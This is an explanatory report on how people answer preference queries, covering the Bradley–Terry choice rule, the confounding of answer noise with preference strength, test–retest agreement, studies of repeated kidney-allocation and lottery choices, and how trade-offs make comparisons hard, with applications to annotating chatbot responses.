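# How people answer preference queries: inconsistency, effort, fatigue, ties and response time

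## What a preference query asks of a person

A preference query shows a person two or more options and asks which they prefer. Companies that train chatbots ask paid annotators to compare pairs of responses, and robotics researchers ask people to compare two movements of a robot arm. Economists and psychologists have asked people to choose between goods, bets and policies for much longer. People in all these fields hope to work out what a person values from many small answers, and then to predict or satisfy preferences they never asked about. This report calls the person who answers the respondent, though some fields say user, annotator, labeler or participant.

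A preference query can be nearly useless if the person can't tell its options apart, even if the answer would be informative in theory. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from the kitchen table and has to learn how fast its user would like it to move. The answer could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the robot starts with no reason to favour any part of that range. It asks whether to reach for the plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The user should pick 4.9 if their ideal speed is below 5 and 5.1 if it is above, so either answer would rule out half of the range. But a person watching the two movements cannot tell them apart, so their answer is close to a coin flip, and a robot that took it at face value would discard half of its hypotheses almost at random.

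### Utility and the Bradley–Terry rule

Utility is a number for how much a respondent values an option; machine-learning papers often call it reward. Researchers can't observe it directly. The review *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* calls it subjective value and describes it as a latent variable that researchers for decades could only infer from choices. The utility gap is the difference in utility between a query's two options, and its size is the strength of preference.

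Suppose the robot's user likes 3 metres per second best and utility falls by 1 for every metre per second away from that. Then 4.9 is 1.9 away from the ideal and 5.1 is 2.1 away, so their utilities differ by 0.2. A query comparing 4.5 and 5.5 cuts the range at the same point, but the two utilities differ by 1.

A single choice shows at most which option a person prefers, not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. An observer cannot tell from these choices which preference is stronger. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain. A strong preference for a good result over a mediocre one might justify a small risk of disaster, but a slight preference may not.

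To get from choices to utilities, an analyst needs an assumption about how often people pick the option they value less. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952 and which Kaufmann and colleagues call the de facto standard:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−scale × gap))

Here P(A) is the chance that the respondent chooses option A, and the gap is the utility of A minus the utility of B. The scale is a multiplier that sets how sharply choices respond to the gap. For the two plate queries it gives these chances of choosing the slower speed:

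| | Gap of 0.2 (4.9 or 5.1 m/s) | Gap of 1 (4.5 or 5.5 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of 1 | 55% | 73% |
| Scale of 5 | 73% | 99.3% |

A low scale means a lot of answer noise, which is variation in a respondent's answers that the utilities do not explain. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that as the scale approaches zero, the respondent becomes equally likely to choose any option, whatever its utility, and that as the scale approaches infinity, the respondent always chooses the option with the highest utility.

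Under the rule, the rate of contrary answers depends only on the gap and the scale. Two queries that match on both must produce the same rate, even if one shows two short sentences and the other two dense pages. An analyst who thinks the dense pages are harder has to let the scale vary from query to query.

### Noisy people with strong preferences

The figure of 73% appears twice in the table, which illustrates the central difficulty in interpreting choices: different people can produce the same ones. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both like 3 metres per second best. Ana's utility falls by 1 for every metre per second away from that, and her scale is 5. Ben's utility falls by 5, and his scale is 1, so he cares five times as much about speed and is five times as noisy. On the query with 4.9 and 5.1, scale times utility gap is 1 for both users, so both pick the slower speed 73% of the time.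 On the query with 4.5 and 5.5, it is 5 for both, and it is likewise equal for any other pair of speeds. A thousand more queries would estimate this product more precisely, but they still wouldn't show whether a user cares mildly and chooses carefully, like Ana, or cares strongly and chooses erratically, like Ben.

Statisticians say that the data identify only the product of scale and coefficients. The common convention of setting the scale to 1 doesn't solve this problem. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that it only restates that nobody has estimated more than the product. Bierlaire warns that a scale the data cannot identify still exists, and that it matters once someone applies the model in a new setting.

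The robot can still learn Ben's ranking of speeds. If his scale stays the same from one query to the next, it cancels out of any ratio between his gaps, so the robot can also learn that the difference between 4.5 and 5.5 matters five times as much to him as the difference between 4.9 and 5.1. Choices over many queries can therefore reveal the relative strength of one person's preferences, but the scale may not stay the same. If Ben grows tired halfway through, the gaps in the later queries will seem to shrink.

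This confusion causes problems when comparing people. Suppose the robot also learns how much distance its users want it to keep from obstacles, and a third user's estimated weights for speed and distance are both half of Ana's. The third user may care half as much about both, or her answers may be twice as noisy. Choice modellers built models to separate these explanations across whole populations. Hess and Rose argue that the effort was misguided, because the standard model "perfectly confounds scale with taste sensitivity". They say the new models fitted better only because they allowed more flexible distributions. They make an exception for analysts who tie scale to something measurable about the respondent or the choice situation, or who add another measurement.

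As in that exception, the general remedy is to use information from outside the choices. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) lists four options for a closely related model: fixing one of the utility weights, expressing utility in known units of money, fixing the noise by convention, or finding other information that settles the scale of utility. Each option has a drawback. If utility is measured in money, for instance, strength of preference means willingness to pay.

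Work on AI training makes the same choices, often without much comment. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator their own scale and treats it as a measure of commitment, with 1 for the ideal annotator and 0 for someone who labels at random. This assumes that every response has one true utility, which all annotators share. Without that assumption, a low value could mean either that the annotator is lazy or that their preferences are mild.

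Direct preference optimization, a common way of training a language model on pairwise choices, conventionally sets annotator noise to 1. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the method's main coefficient is the penalty for departing from the original model divided by the annotators' noise. Assuming noisier annotators therefore has the same effect on the coefficient as loosening the penalty.

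### Reading, valuing, comparing, responding

The Bradley–Terry rule doesn't describe how a person arrives at an answer, but survey researchers have a useful account. In *Background Papers*, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues divide the respondent's task into understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, judging it and selecting a response, and they find that errors can occur at every step. Someone who hears "Have you seen a doctor in the past two weeks?" may misunderstand the period, forget a visit, misjudge its date, or leave it out from embarrassment. People also skip steps, and some settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. A person answering a preference query goes through a similar sequence of reading or watching the options, valuing each one, comparing them and responding.

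Researchers can observe reading better than any other step. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurry until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the software could log what each person read and for how long. Participants often stopped before the end of a response, and they skipped more of the response they rejected than of the one they chose. The researchers suspect that people spot the weaker response early. The data would also fit a more troubling explanation, that a response loses because its best part comes last and participants don't read that far.

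The steps also overlap. Participants reread something in 54% of trials, and 74% of those who did finished on the response they then chose, which looks like a final check on a decision already made. Revealing text with a mouse is slower and less natural than normal reading, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary annotation.

Reading also takes up much of the delay. Participants who agreed with each other spent about 315 milliseconds per word on the responses, and those who disagreed spent about 338. That is roughly a minute and a half for a pair of average length, 272 words. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) models non-decision time, the time a person needs to perceive and encode a query, as a constant for each person. This seems reasonable for two simple pictures but doubtful for two texts whose length changes from query to query.

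A misunderstanding at this step may not make a person's answers inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. If each applies their own reading consistently, their answers are good evidence about something other than what the query was meant to measure, and repeating the question will not reveal the mistake.

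Valuing the options assumes that a person already has preferences about them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey and decision research to argue that people often don't. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time, which suggested that many had answered without a settled opinion. In other cases, people build a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices though they describe the same odds. Ghafouri and colleagues are concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden material, and they concede that many comparisons of two concrete responses probably do rest on stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

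If an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry rule converts that rate into a scale times gap of about 1.1. The result is the same whether the annotator weighs real considerations that come to mind in varying degrees, or has no view and leans towards whichever response is on the left.

The choice rule was designed to model the comparison step. Noise affects this step most when the gap between the options' values is small, and a respondent can reduce its effect by putting in more effort and thinking for longer. The drift-diffusion model represents this trade-off explicitly by having noisy evidence accumulate until it reaches a boundary. In the version that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses, choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule with a scale equal to twice the boundary, so the scale measures the respondent's caution.

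People sometimes press the wrong button. In the mouse-tracking study, participants could not go back, and the researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials in which someone had viewed less than a tenth of the words; accidental clicks may explain some of these. Such slips fit the rule badly because they don't become rarer as the gap grows. At a scale of 5 and a gap of 1, the rule predicts about one contrary answer in 150. A respondent who presses the wrong button once in 50 tries will exceed that rate even on the easiest query in the set, and the analyst will underestimate their scale.

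An estimated scale thus combines the random errors from all the steps, while systematic errors end up in the estimated utilities. Each step also adds to the time and mental effort it takes to answer the query. A respondent who wants to save effort can do every step less thoroughly and give the first answer that seems acceptable.

### What a researcher can record

A preference query asks for at least a choice, and many datasets record only that. Some interfaces also accept a tie ("about equal") or an abstention, which covers "I don't know", "cannot compare" and a skipped query. The wording of these options matters. In the plate example, a user who can tell the two speeds apart but likes them equally might press "about equal", and so might a user who sees no difference. In their user study, Bıyık and colleagues had participants rate how easy each choice was and say whether they could tell the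 options apart.

Measuring response time, from the display of the query to the answer, takes no extra effort from the respondent. Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as a rough sign of preference strength, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. But an answer may also be fast because the person reads quickly or the text is short, so their method ranks times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from a single annotator.

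A researcher can also put the same query to the same person twice. Test–retest agreement is the share of repeated queries that get the same answer both times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two chatbot responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs with their earlier answers hidden. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. If the two sessions were independent and every comparison were equally close, this would mean an 80% chance of preferring one response and a 20% chance of preferring the other (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The 75 comparisons probably mixed near-certain choices with near coin flips, and ten people are too few to say much about annotators in general.

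Repeating a query gives direct evidence of noise without any assumption about utilities. But it does not solve the problem of Ana and Ben, because any number of repeats of one query can only show how often the respondent chooses A. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that rate depends on the product of scale and gap.

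## Inconsistent answers when the options are close

Since at least the mid-twentieth century, economists have repeated queries to measure how inconsistent people's answers are. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same small bets repeatedly. Nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard finished the experiment. Each card showed a poker hand and a prize, and the player could bet five cents that a roll of five dice would beat the hand. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that the students could gamble with their pay of a dollar an hour and kept what they won.

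Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prize at which a player took the bet half of the time, and treated the player as indifferent between betting and passing at that prize. Suppose a player risks five cents for a one-in-three chance of winning 12 cents, and accepts half of the time. If passing has a utility of 0 and losing five cents has a utility of −1, indifference requires 1/3 × u(12 cents) − 2/3 = 0, so winning 12 cents has a utility of 2. Repeating this with other chances of winning gives more points on the player's utility curve.

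Under this method, two options have equal utility when a person's answers split evenly between them. The method therefore can't test whether people contradict themselves more when options are close, because its definition of closeness makes that true. Testing this requires a measure of closeness that doesn't come from the repeated answers.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, put 100 pairs of gambles to people on two occasions. They wanted to compare several more general theories with expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If someone picks gamble A on one occasion and gamble B on the other, no theory that gives them a fixed ranking can account for both answers, so the analyst has to add a model of noise to each theory before comparing them.

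### Two weeks of kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They designed three of the six to be clear, so that nearly everyone would favour the same patient, and three to be contested. A participant's stability on a comparison is the share of times they chose the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%.

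| | Average stability, clear comparisons | Average stability, contested comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Study One (19 people, 4 features per patient) | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Study Two (52 people, 5 features per patient) | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |

In Study Two, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six questions. Accidental clicks explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

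To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each participant's answers, with one weight for each patient feature, such as years of life gained or dependents. The sum of a patient's weighted features is a priority score, which estimates utility. Participants' answers were less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer. Across the contested comparisons of Study Two, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43.

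This correlation is better evidence than the contrast in the table. In two of the three clear comparisons in Study Two, one patient was at least as good on every feature, if longer waits and more dependents count in a patient's favour. Either the large gap or the lack of a trade-off could explain why participants hardly ever wavered. The contested comparisons all involved trade-offs, so the presence or absence of a trade-off can't explain a link between closeness and inconsistency among them.

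In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Answers were again less stable when the priority scores were closer.

Each study has a flaw that the other avoids. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights partly from the repeated comparisons, so a participant who answered one inconsistently would tend to get a small estimated utility gap on it. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights only from the other comparisons, but their measure of closeness mixes the utility gap with the overall size of a participant's weights. A participant who answers everything inconsistently will therefore seem to find everything close. Boerstler and colleagues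 avoided this by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size. Since both teams found the same pattern, closeness probably does make people less consistent.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, to see whether a person's priorities held from day to day. In Study Two, two session models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This small gap understates how consistent people are, because the models used to compare different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while each session model learned from only 60 answers and was bound to be rough. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule with no errors, the session models agreed only 89% of the time.

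### From agreement to probability

Stability needs many repeats. With two answers to each query, researchers can calculate test–retest agreement and work back to a probability. If a respondent chooses the option they favour with probability p each time, they choose it twice with probability p² and choose the other option twice with probability (1 − p)². So:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A respondent who flips a coin has a p of 0.5 and still agrees with themselves half of the time. Agreement of 68% is therefore 18 points above chance. Solving for p gives:

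p = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

The ten people who repeated 75 comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were judging answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal details and the other did not. People agreed with themselves more often when their first answer had been a strong one:

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Implied p | Scale × gap |
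|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.80 | 1.4 |

The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry rule, under which scale times gap is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). On these figures, "much better" corresponds to about twice the gap of "slightly better", but the sample is too small to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference in agreement runs from about −7 to 37 points. For the overall rate it runs from about 57% to 79%, so p could be between 0.69 and 0.88. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the 75 comparisons are independent, and they came from only ten people.

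The formula also assumes that p is the same for every comparison. Suppose instead that people were certain about 36% of the comparisons and flipped a coin on the other 64%. Agreement would again be 68% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the average chance of choosing the favoured option would be 0.68. Any mixture that produces 68% agreement gives an average of at least 0.68 and at most 0.80.

Differences between people have a similar effect in the kidney data. On the contested comparisons in Study Two, some people never changed their answers, while others chose each option nearly half the time. With that much variation, test–retest agreement comes to roughly 80%. It would have been 76% if everyone had been 86% stable.

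The assumption that the two answers are independent may also fail. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which raises agreement. A change of mind between the sessions lowers agreement, even if neither answer was noisy.

Some of the changed answers may have been ties. All 75 first answers favoured one response, but on the repeat participants could also choose "about the same", which would mean they no longer preferred that response. In the main data, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. If the repeats had the same share of ties, and each counted as a change, agreement among the remaining answers would be 83% and p would be 0.91.

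Inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict people's answers. Even a model that always predicted the response a person favours would be wrong whenever that person chose the other one. Its accuracy would equal the average p, which for "much better" answers lies between 74% and 85% if the formula's other assumptions hold. The researchers trained and tested their reward model on such answers and got an accuracy of 72.8%, which may be close to the highest possible on this data.

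### Why the same person answers differently

An analyst can't tell from a p of 0.80 why the respondent chose the other option 20% of the time. The respondent may have been unable to tell the options apart, like the person choosing between robot speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Psychologists see similar inconsistency when they ask which of two pictures has more dots or which of two bars is longer. Difficulty telling the options apart can't explain much of the inconsistency in the experiments with gambles and kidneys, where participants read the differences as numbers on a card or screen. When respondents can't tell the options apart, asking again won't help, and the researcher needs options that differ more.

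Other respondents see the difference but value the options imprecisely. A participant might give more weight to a patient's dependents on Monday and to years of life on Tuesday. If these fluctuations are about the same size on every query, they will reverse an answer only when the utility gap is small, which fits the link between stability and priority scores. Such a respondent still has a preference, and averaging their answers over enough repeats will reveal it.

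Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent participant would produce much the same pattern. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one today and the other tomorrow while applying the same priorities. The researchers add that the patients themselves would not be indifferent.

The respondent also may not have formed a preference yet. Keswani and colleagues raise this possibility for the less stable half of their participants, who kept weighing many features in every session. These participants might settle on a view after more comparisons, in which case a developer should wait and use their later answers. Or they might already have a view but think each case through afresh because so much is at stake. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, don't show which is true of a given person.

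Some changed answers may be improvements. If a participant has good reason to answer differently after thinking harder about who should get a kidney, the later answer is the better guide. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Random noise around a fixed preference would not produce that trend, so something else was also changing, but it could have been tiredness as easily as reflection.

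### Switching on purpose

People may also give different answers because they want to. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; final version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva tested this idea with 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles. Participants chose one lottery from each pair, and the roll of a four-sided die determined the payout. In one pair, the first lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, with 20 tokens worth a dollar.

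In the first part of the experiment, participants answered each of ten questions three times, with the repeats far apart and unannounced. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them about the repeats in advance. The experimenters paid out on one randomly chosen round.

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of participants contradicted themselves on at least one question, compared with 71% when the repeats came in a row. Imprecise valuation is a natural explanation for the spaced repeats, because a person may misjudge a lottery at one moment and not at another, but it is less natural when people know they are seeing the same question again on the next screen. Participants also didn't seem to reconsider the question each time. They took a median of 7 seconds over a hard question the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat, about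 as long as it takes to move the mouse.

At the end, Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants why they had switched, and two coders sorted the replies. The coders agreed on how to classify the replies of 52 participants who had switched in the later part. Of these, 41 said they had switched deliberately, most often to hedge or diversify, six said they had changed their minds, and none called it a mistake.

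In a separate test, participants could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin flip choose between the two lotteries. Twenty-nine percent paid to do so at least once. Someone who simply valued one lottery more would not pay to risk getting the other.

The researchers then ran three short experiments with other students, who answered a single question three times in a row. In one, with stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 people switched answers. So did 16 of 47 who chose between payments at different dates, and 24 of 57 who chose how to share money with two strangers.

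The argument assumes that a person's utilities stay the same from one screen to the next. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that if utilities shift even between consecutive repeats, ordinary noise could explain the switching. People told that they will get the same question three times may also take this as an invitation to vary their answers, then give a sensible reason when asked. The paid coin flip is less open to both objections, but far fewer people chose it, so the 71% may overstate how many people want to randomise.

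Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review the later evidence in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. In experiments by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 28% of people chose differently when they made the same choice twice, and 53% accepted a free coin flip. Wording seems to matter a great deal, because people took a random draw less than 10% of the time when Permana labelled it "I am not sure what to choose". Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that people sometimes randomise deliberately, but also make mistakes and change their preferences, and economists still disagree about how much each contributes to inconsistent answers.

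These experiments also complicate the claim that people contradict themselves when options are close. On each of the four questions with no obvious winner, between 39% and 51% of participants gave inconsistent answers to the spaced repeats, compared with at most 6% on the questions with an obvious winner. Yet one question with an obvious winner offered 17, 17, 18 or 18 tokens against a certain 17, so the averages differed by only half a token. In the example above, which has no obvious winner, they differ by 5.5. If utility were just the number of tokens, the Bradley–Terry rule would predict more contradictions on the question with the smaller gap, but there were fewer.

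Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that earlier experimenters, including Mosteller and Nogee, confused closeness in value with the lack of an obvious winner, because options that are close in value also tend to lack one. When Agranov and Ortoleva estimated each participant's utilities from a separate investment task, the utility gaps between options explained little of the difference between hard and easy questions. However, one investment decision gives only a crude estimate of someone's utilities, so a real effect of closeness could be hard to see. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the inconsistency. They found that it was associated with conflicts between salient attributes, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes, and that task difficulty and cognitive load could not explain it.

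Hedging makes sense when people will receive what they choose. Annotators who compare two chatbot responses usually won't, so they probably switch deliberately less often, although the experiments above don't test that. Deliberate switching can mislead an analyst who uses the Bradley–Terry rule, because the analyst will infer from an even split that the options have equal utility, when the person may prefer a mixture to either option alone.

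### Testing answers for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four measures of consistency for deciding what annotators' answers contain, based on the idea that a person with a genuine preference should answer the same way under equivalent conditions. They link poor results to particular failures: answers from people who have no view ("non-attitudes"), preferences constructed on the spot, settling for the first acceptable answer ("satisficing"), and differing interpretations of the question.

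| Measure | What the researcher compares | Linked failure | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at different times | Non-attitudes | Close options, a real change of mind, deliberate switching |
| Framing | The same meaning in different words | Constructed preferences | Ordinary noise, wordings that differ in meaning |
| Order | The same options in swapped positions | Satisficing | Ordinary noise, favouring whatever one reads first |
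| Cross-item | Different items about the same value | Differing interpretations | Items that don't belong together |

Poor temporal consistency does not always indicate a non-attitude. Participants in the kidney experiments gave the same answer 99% of the time on clear comparisons and about 86% of the time on contested ones, so they evidently had views about who should get a kidney. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants changed their answers within seconds, and most said they did so deliberately. Low agreement between a person's repeated answers is stronger evidence that they lack a view when it persists on queries where one option should be much better.

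Ghafouri and colleagues looked for temporal inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

But the researchers used the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences. They counted instability on a bland greeting as a non-attitude, and instability on a value-laden question mostly as construction. Because they assumed the link when classifying, the classification can't confirm it. Unstable scores also don't necessarily mean unstable choices. An annotator whose idea of a 50 drifts over time will score the same response differently on different days, but may still rank any two responses the same way.

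To study framing, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues believe the annotator built a judgment from the surface wording, but the annotator may instead have failed to realise that the second request was just as dangerous.

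Framing accounts only for the part of such differences that exceeds how much the same people would differ on two copies of the same wording, so a researcher needs to know that baseline. PluriHarms did not measure it, because its annotators never rated identical prompts twice. In PRISM, some annotators' ratings moved by more than 30 points with no change of wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency does bias the results, collecting more answers from similar people won't remove the bias. But part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the rating scale, because an annotator who rates almost everything near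 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Their main experiments cover only the temporal and framing measures, but the agreement formula can help interpret the order measure. Suppose someone picks the left-hand response with probability q, regardless of its content. If the researcher swaps the sides on the repeat, this person will prefer the same response both times with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for a q of 0.9 and never exceeds 50%. The formula for a noisy preference never gives less than 50%, so agreement clearly below half on swapped pairs points to a position bias. That bias would have looked like consistency if the sides had stayed the same. When people also have real preferences, a milder bias can leave agreement above half, so it helps to count how often they choose the left as well. Even a clear bias doesn't prove satisficing, since a careful reader may also favour the response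 they read first.

Cross-item consistency depends on the researcher's judgment about which items measure the same value. Two answers may look contradictory only because the respondent sees a difference that the researcher overlooked. None of the four measures can detect when an annotator misreads a criterion the same way every time. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing how different groups answer the same items, or asking annotators in interviews how they understood the criteria.

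## What makes a comparison hard to answer

People contradict themselves more often when two options are close in utility, but other factors also make a query hard. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) studies about a million choices between lotteries. In the first three of these examples from its data, the second option pays about $7 more on average, yet 9% to 42% of people chose the first option.

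| First option | Second option | Gap in average payout | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 (99%) or $33 (1%) | $25 for sure | $6.90 | 9% |
| −$2 (95%) or $28 (5%) | $1 (75%) or $22 (25%) | $6.80 | 16% |
| $8 (75%) or $52 (25%) | $26 for sure | $7.00 | 42% |
| −$28 (40%), $31 (30%), $29 (15%) or $25 (15%) | $7 for sure | $0.80 | 41% |

People split about as evenly over the $7 gap in the third row as over the 80-cent gap in the fourth. Enke and Shubatt explain that the lottery in the top row is easy to value because it nearly always pays $18, which is less than $25. A lottery that pays either $8 or $52 has no such shortcut. They admit to cherry-picking the examples. Average payout is also not the same as utility, since some of the 42% may enjoy a gamble.

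To remove the effect of personal taste, Enke and Shubatt gave another 1,148 people a task with a right answer. Participants could win $10 for picking the lottery with the higher average payout, regardless of what the lotteries paid. On average, they were wrong 27% of the time. A measure of how differently the two lotteries' payouts were spread explained more than three times as much of the variation in error rates as the gap in average payout did.

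### Trade-offs between attributes

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that comparisons are hard when each option has large advantages that partly cancel out. Their example uses three phone plans. Suppose the customer uses 11.35 gigabytes of data a month:

| | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |
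| Plan B | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| Plan C | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |

Plans B and C both save $11.30 compared with plan A. The customer can easily see that B is better than A, because the fees are almost the same and B's data is cheaper. Comparing C with A is harder, because the customer has to weigh a much higher fee against much cheaper data.

Shubatt and Yang measure how easy a comparison is by dividing the utility gap by the sum of the differences on each attribute, all in units of utility:

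ease = utility gap / sum of attribute differences

The fees for A and B differ by $0.05 and the data charges by $11.35, so the ease is 11.30 / 11.40, or 0.99. For A and C, the differences are $21.05 and $32.35, so the ease is 11.30 / 53.40, or 0.21. The measure reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute.

In their model, the chance of choosing the better option depends only on this ratio. With the settings they use to simulate choices about lotteries and delayed payments, a person would choose B over A 95% of the time but C over A only 56% of the time. The Bradley–Terry rule with a fixed scale would give the same percentage for both comparisons.

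The ratio also helps explain why people in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments wavered less on a question with a smaller gap but an obvious winner. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang line up the payouts from worst to best and compare them rank by rank. If utility is just the number of tokens, payouts of 10, 10, 90 and 90 differ from 32, 45, 45 and 56 by 22, 35, 45 and 34, which averages 34. The gap in average payout is 5.5, so the ease is 5.5 / 34, or 0.16. Between a certain 17 and a lottery paying 17, 17, 18 or 18, the average difference and the gap are both half a token, so the ease is 1.

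Adding attributes makes a comparison harder under this measure only if the options differ on them. For example, if three attributes are equally important, an option scoring 10, 7 and 9 totals 26, and one scoring 3, 15 and 5 totals 23. The attribute differences are 7, 8 and 4, so the ease is 3/19, or 0.16. If the first option instead scores 3, 14 and 9, the totals stay the same, but the options match on the first attribute and differ by only 1 on the second, so the ease rises to 3/5, or 0.6.

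Shubatt and Yang tested the measure by asking people to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. Participants' bonuses depended on how much they saved the customer, so the researchers could calculate the utility gap instead of inferring it from the answers. Participants made 50 choices, and the researchers repeated ten of the problems. People contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one plan was better on almost everything, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were strongest. With stronger trade-offs, they also made more mistakes, took longer and felt less certain. These patterns hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the size of the saving.

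Choosing a phone plan for someone else is mostly arithmetic, so the result might not carry over to matters of taste. In a large set of lottery choices, where people chose for themselves, inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30% as the trade-offs grew stronger. But the researchers had to estimate utilities from those choices, so they couldn't rule out closeness in utility as the explanation as firmly as in the phone experiment.

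### Letting the scale vary

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if two queries have the same utility gap, the harder one must have a lower scale. The agreement formula shows roughly how much lower. If people contradict themselves on 5% of easy comparisons, they choose the option they favour 97% of the time, and scale times gap is 3.6. If they contradict themselves on 20% of hard comparisons, they choose the option they favour 89% of the time, and scale times gap is 2.1. If the gaps are equal and everyone is equally consistent, the scale for the hard comparisons is therefore a little over half the scale for the easy ones.

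Choice modellers worked on this idea well before these experiments. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2001, proposed a choice rule in which the scale depends on effort and complexity:

P(i) = exp(scale(effort, complexity) × utility of i) / sum of the same term over all options

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry rule. Swait and Adamowicz assume that people have limited mental effort and put more of it into decisions where a better choice would bring a larger gain, so they think harder about a main course than about a brand of cola. With no effort, all options look the same and people choose at random. At a given level of effort, a more complex task lowers the scale, which makes choices more random.

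The overall effect of complexity is less certain, because people may try harder when a task is harder. Swait and Adamowicz cite Keller and Staelin's proposal that people's choices improve as a task becomes more complex, up to a point, and then get worse. If that is right, the easiest queries won't always get the most reliable answers.

Since analysts can't observe effort, Swait and Adamowicz relate the scale to complexity, which they measure with entropy:

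entropy = −sum of P × ln(P) over all options

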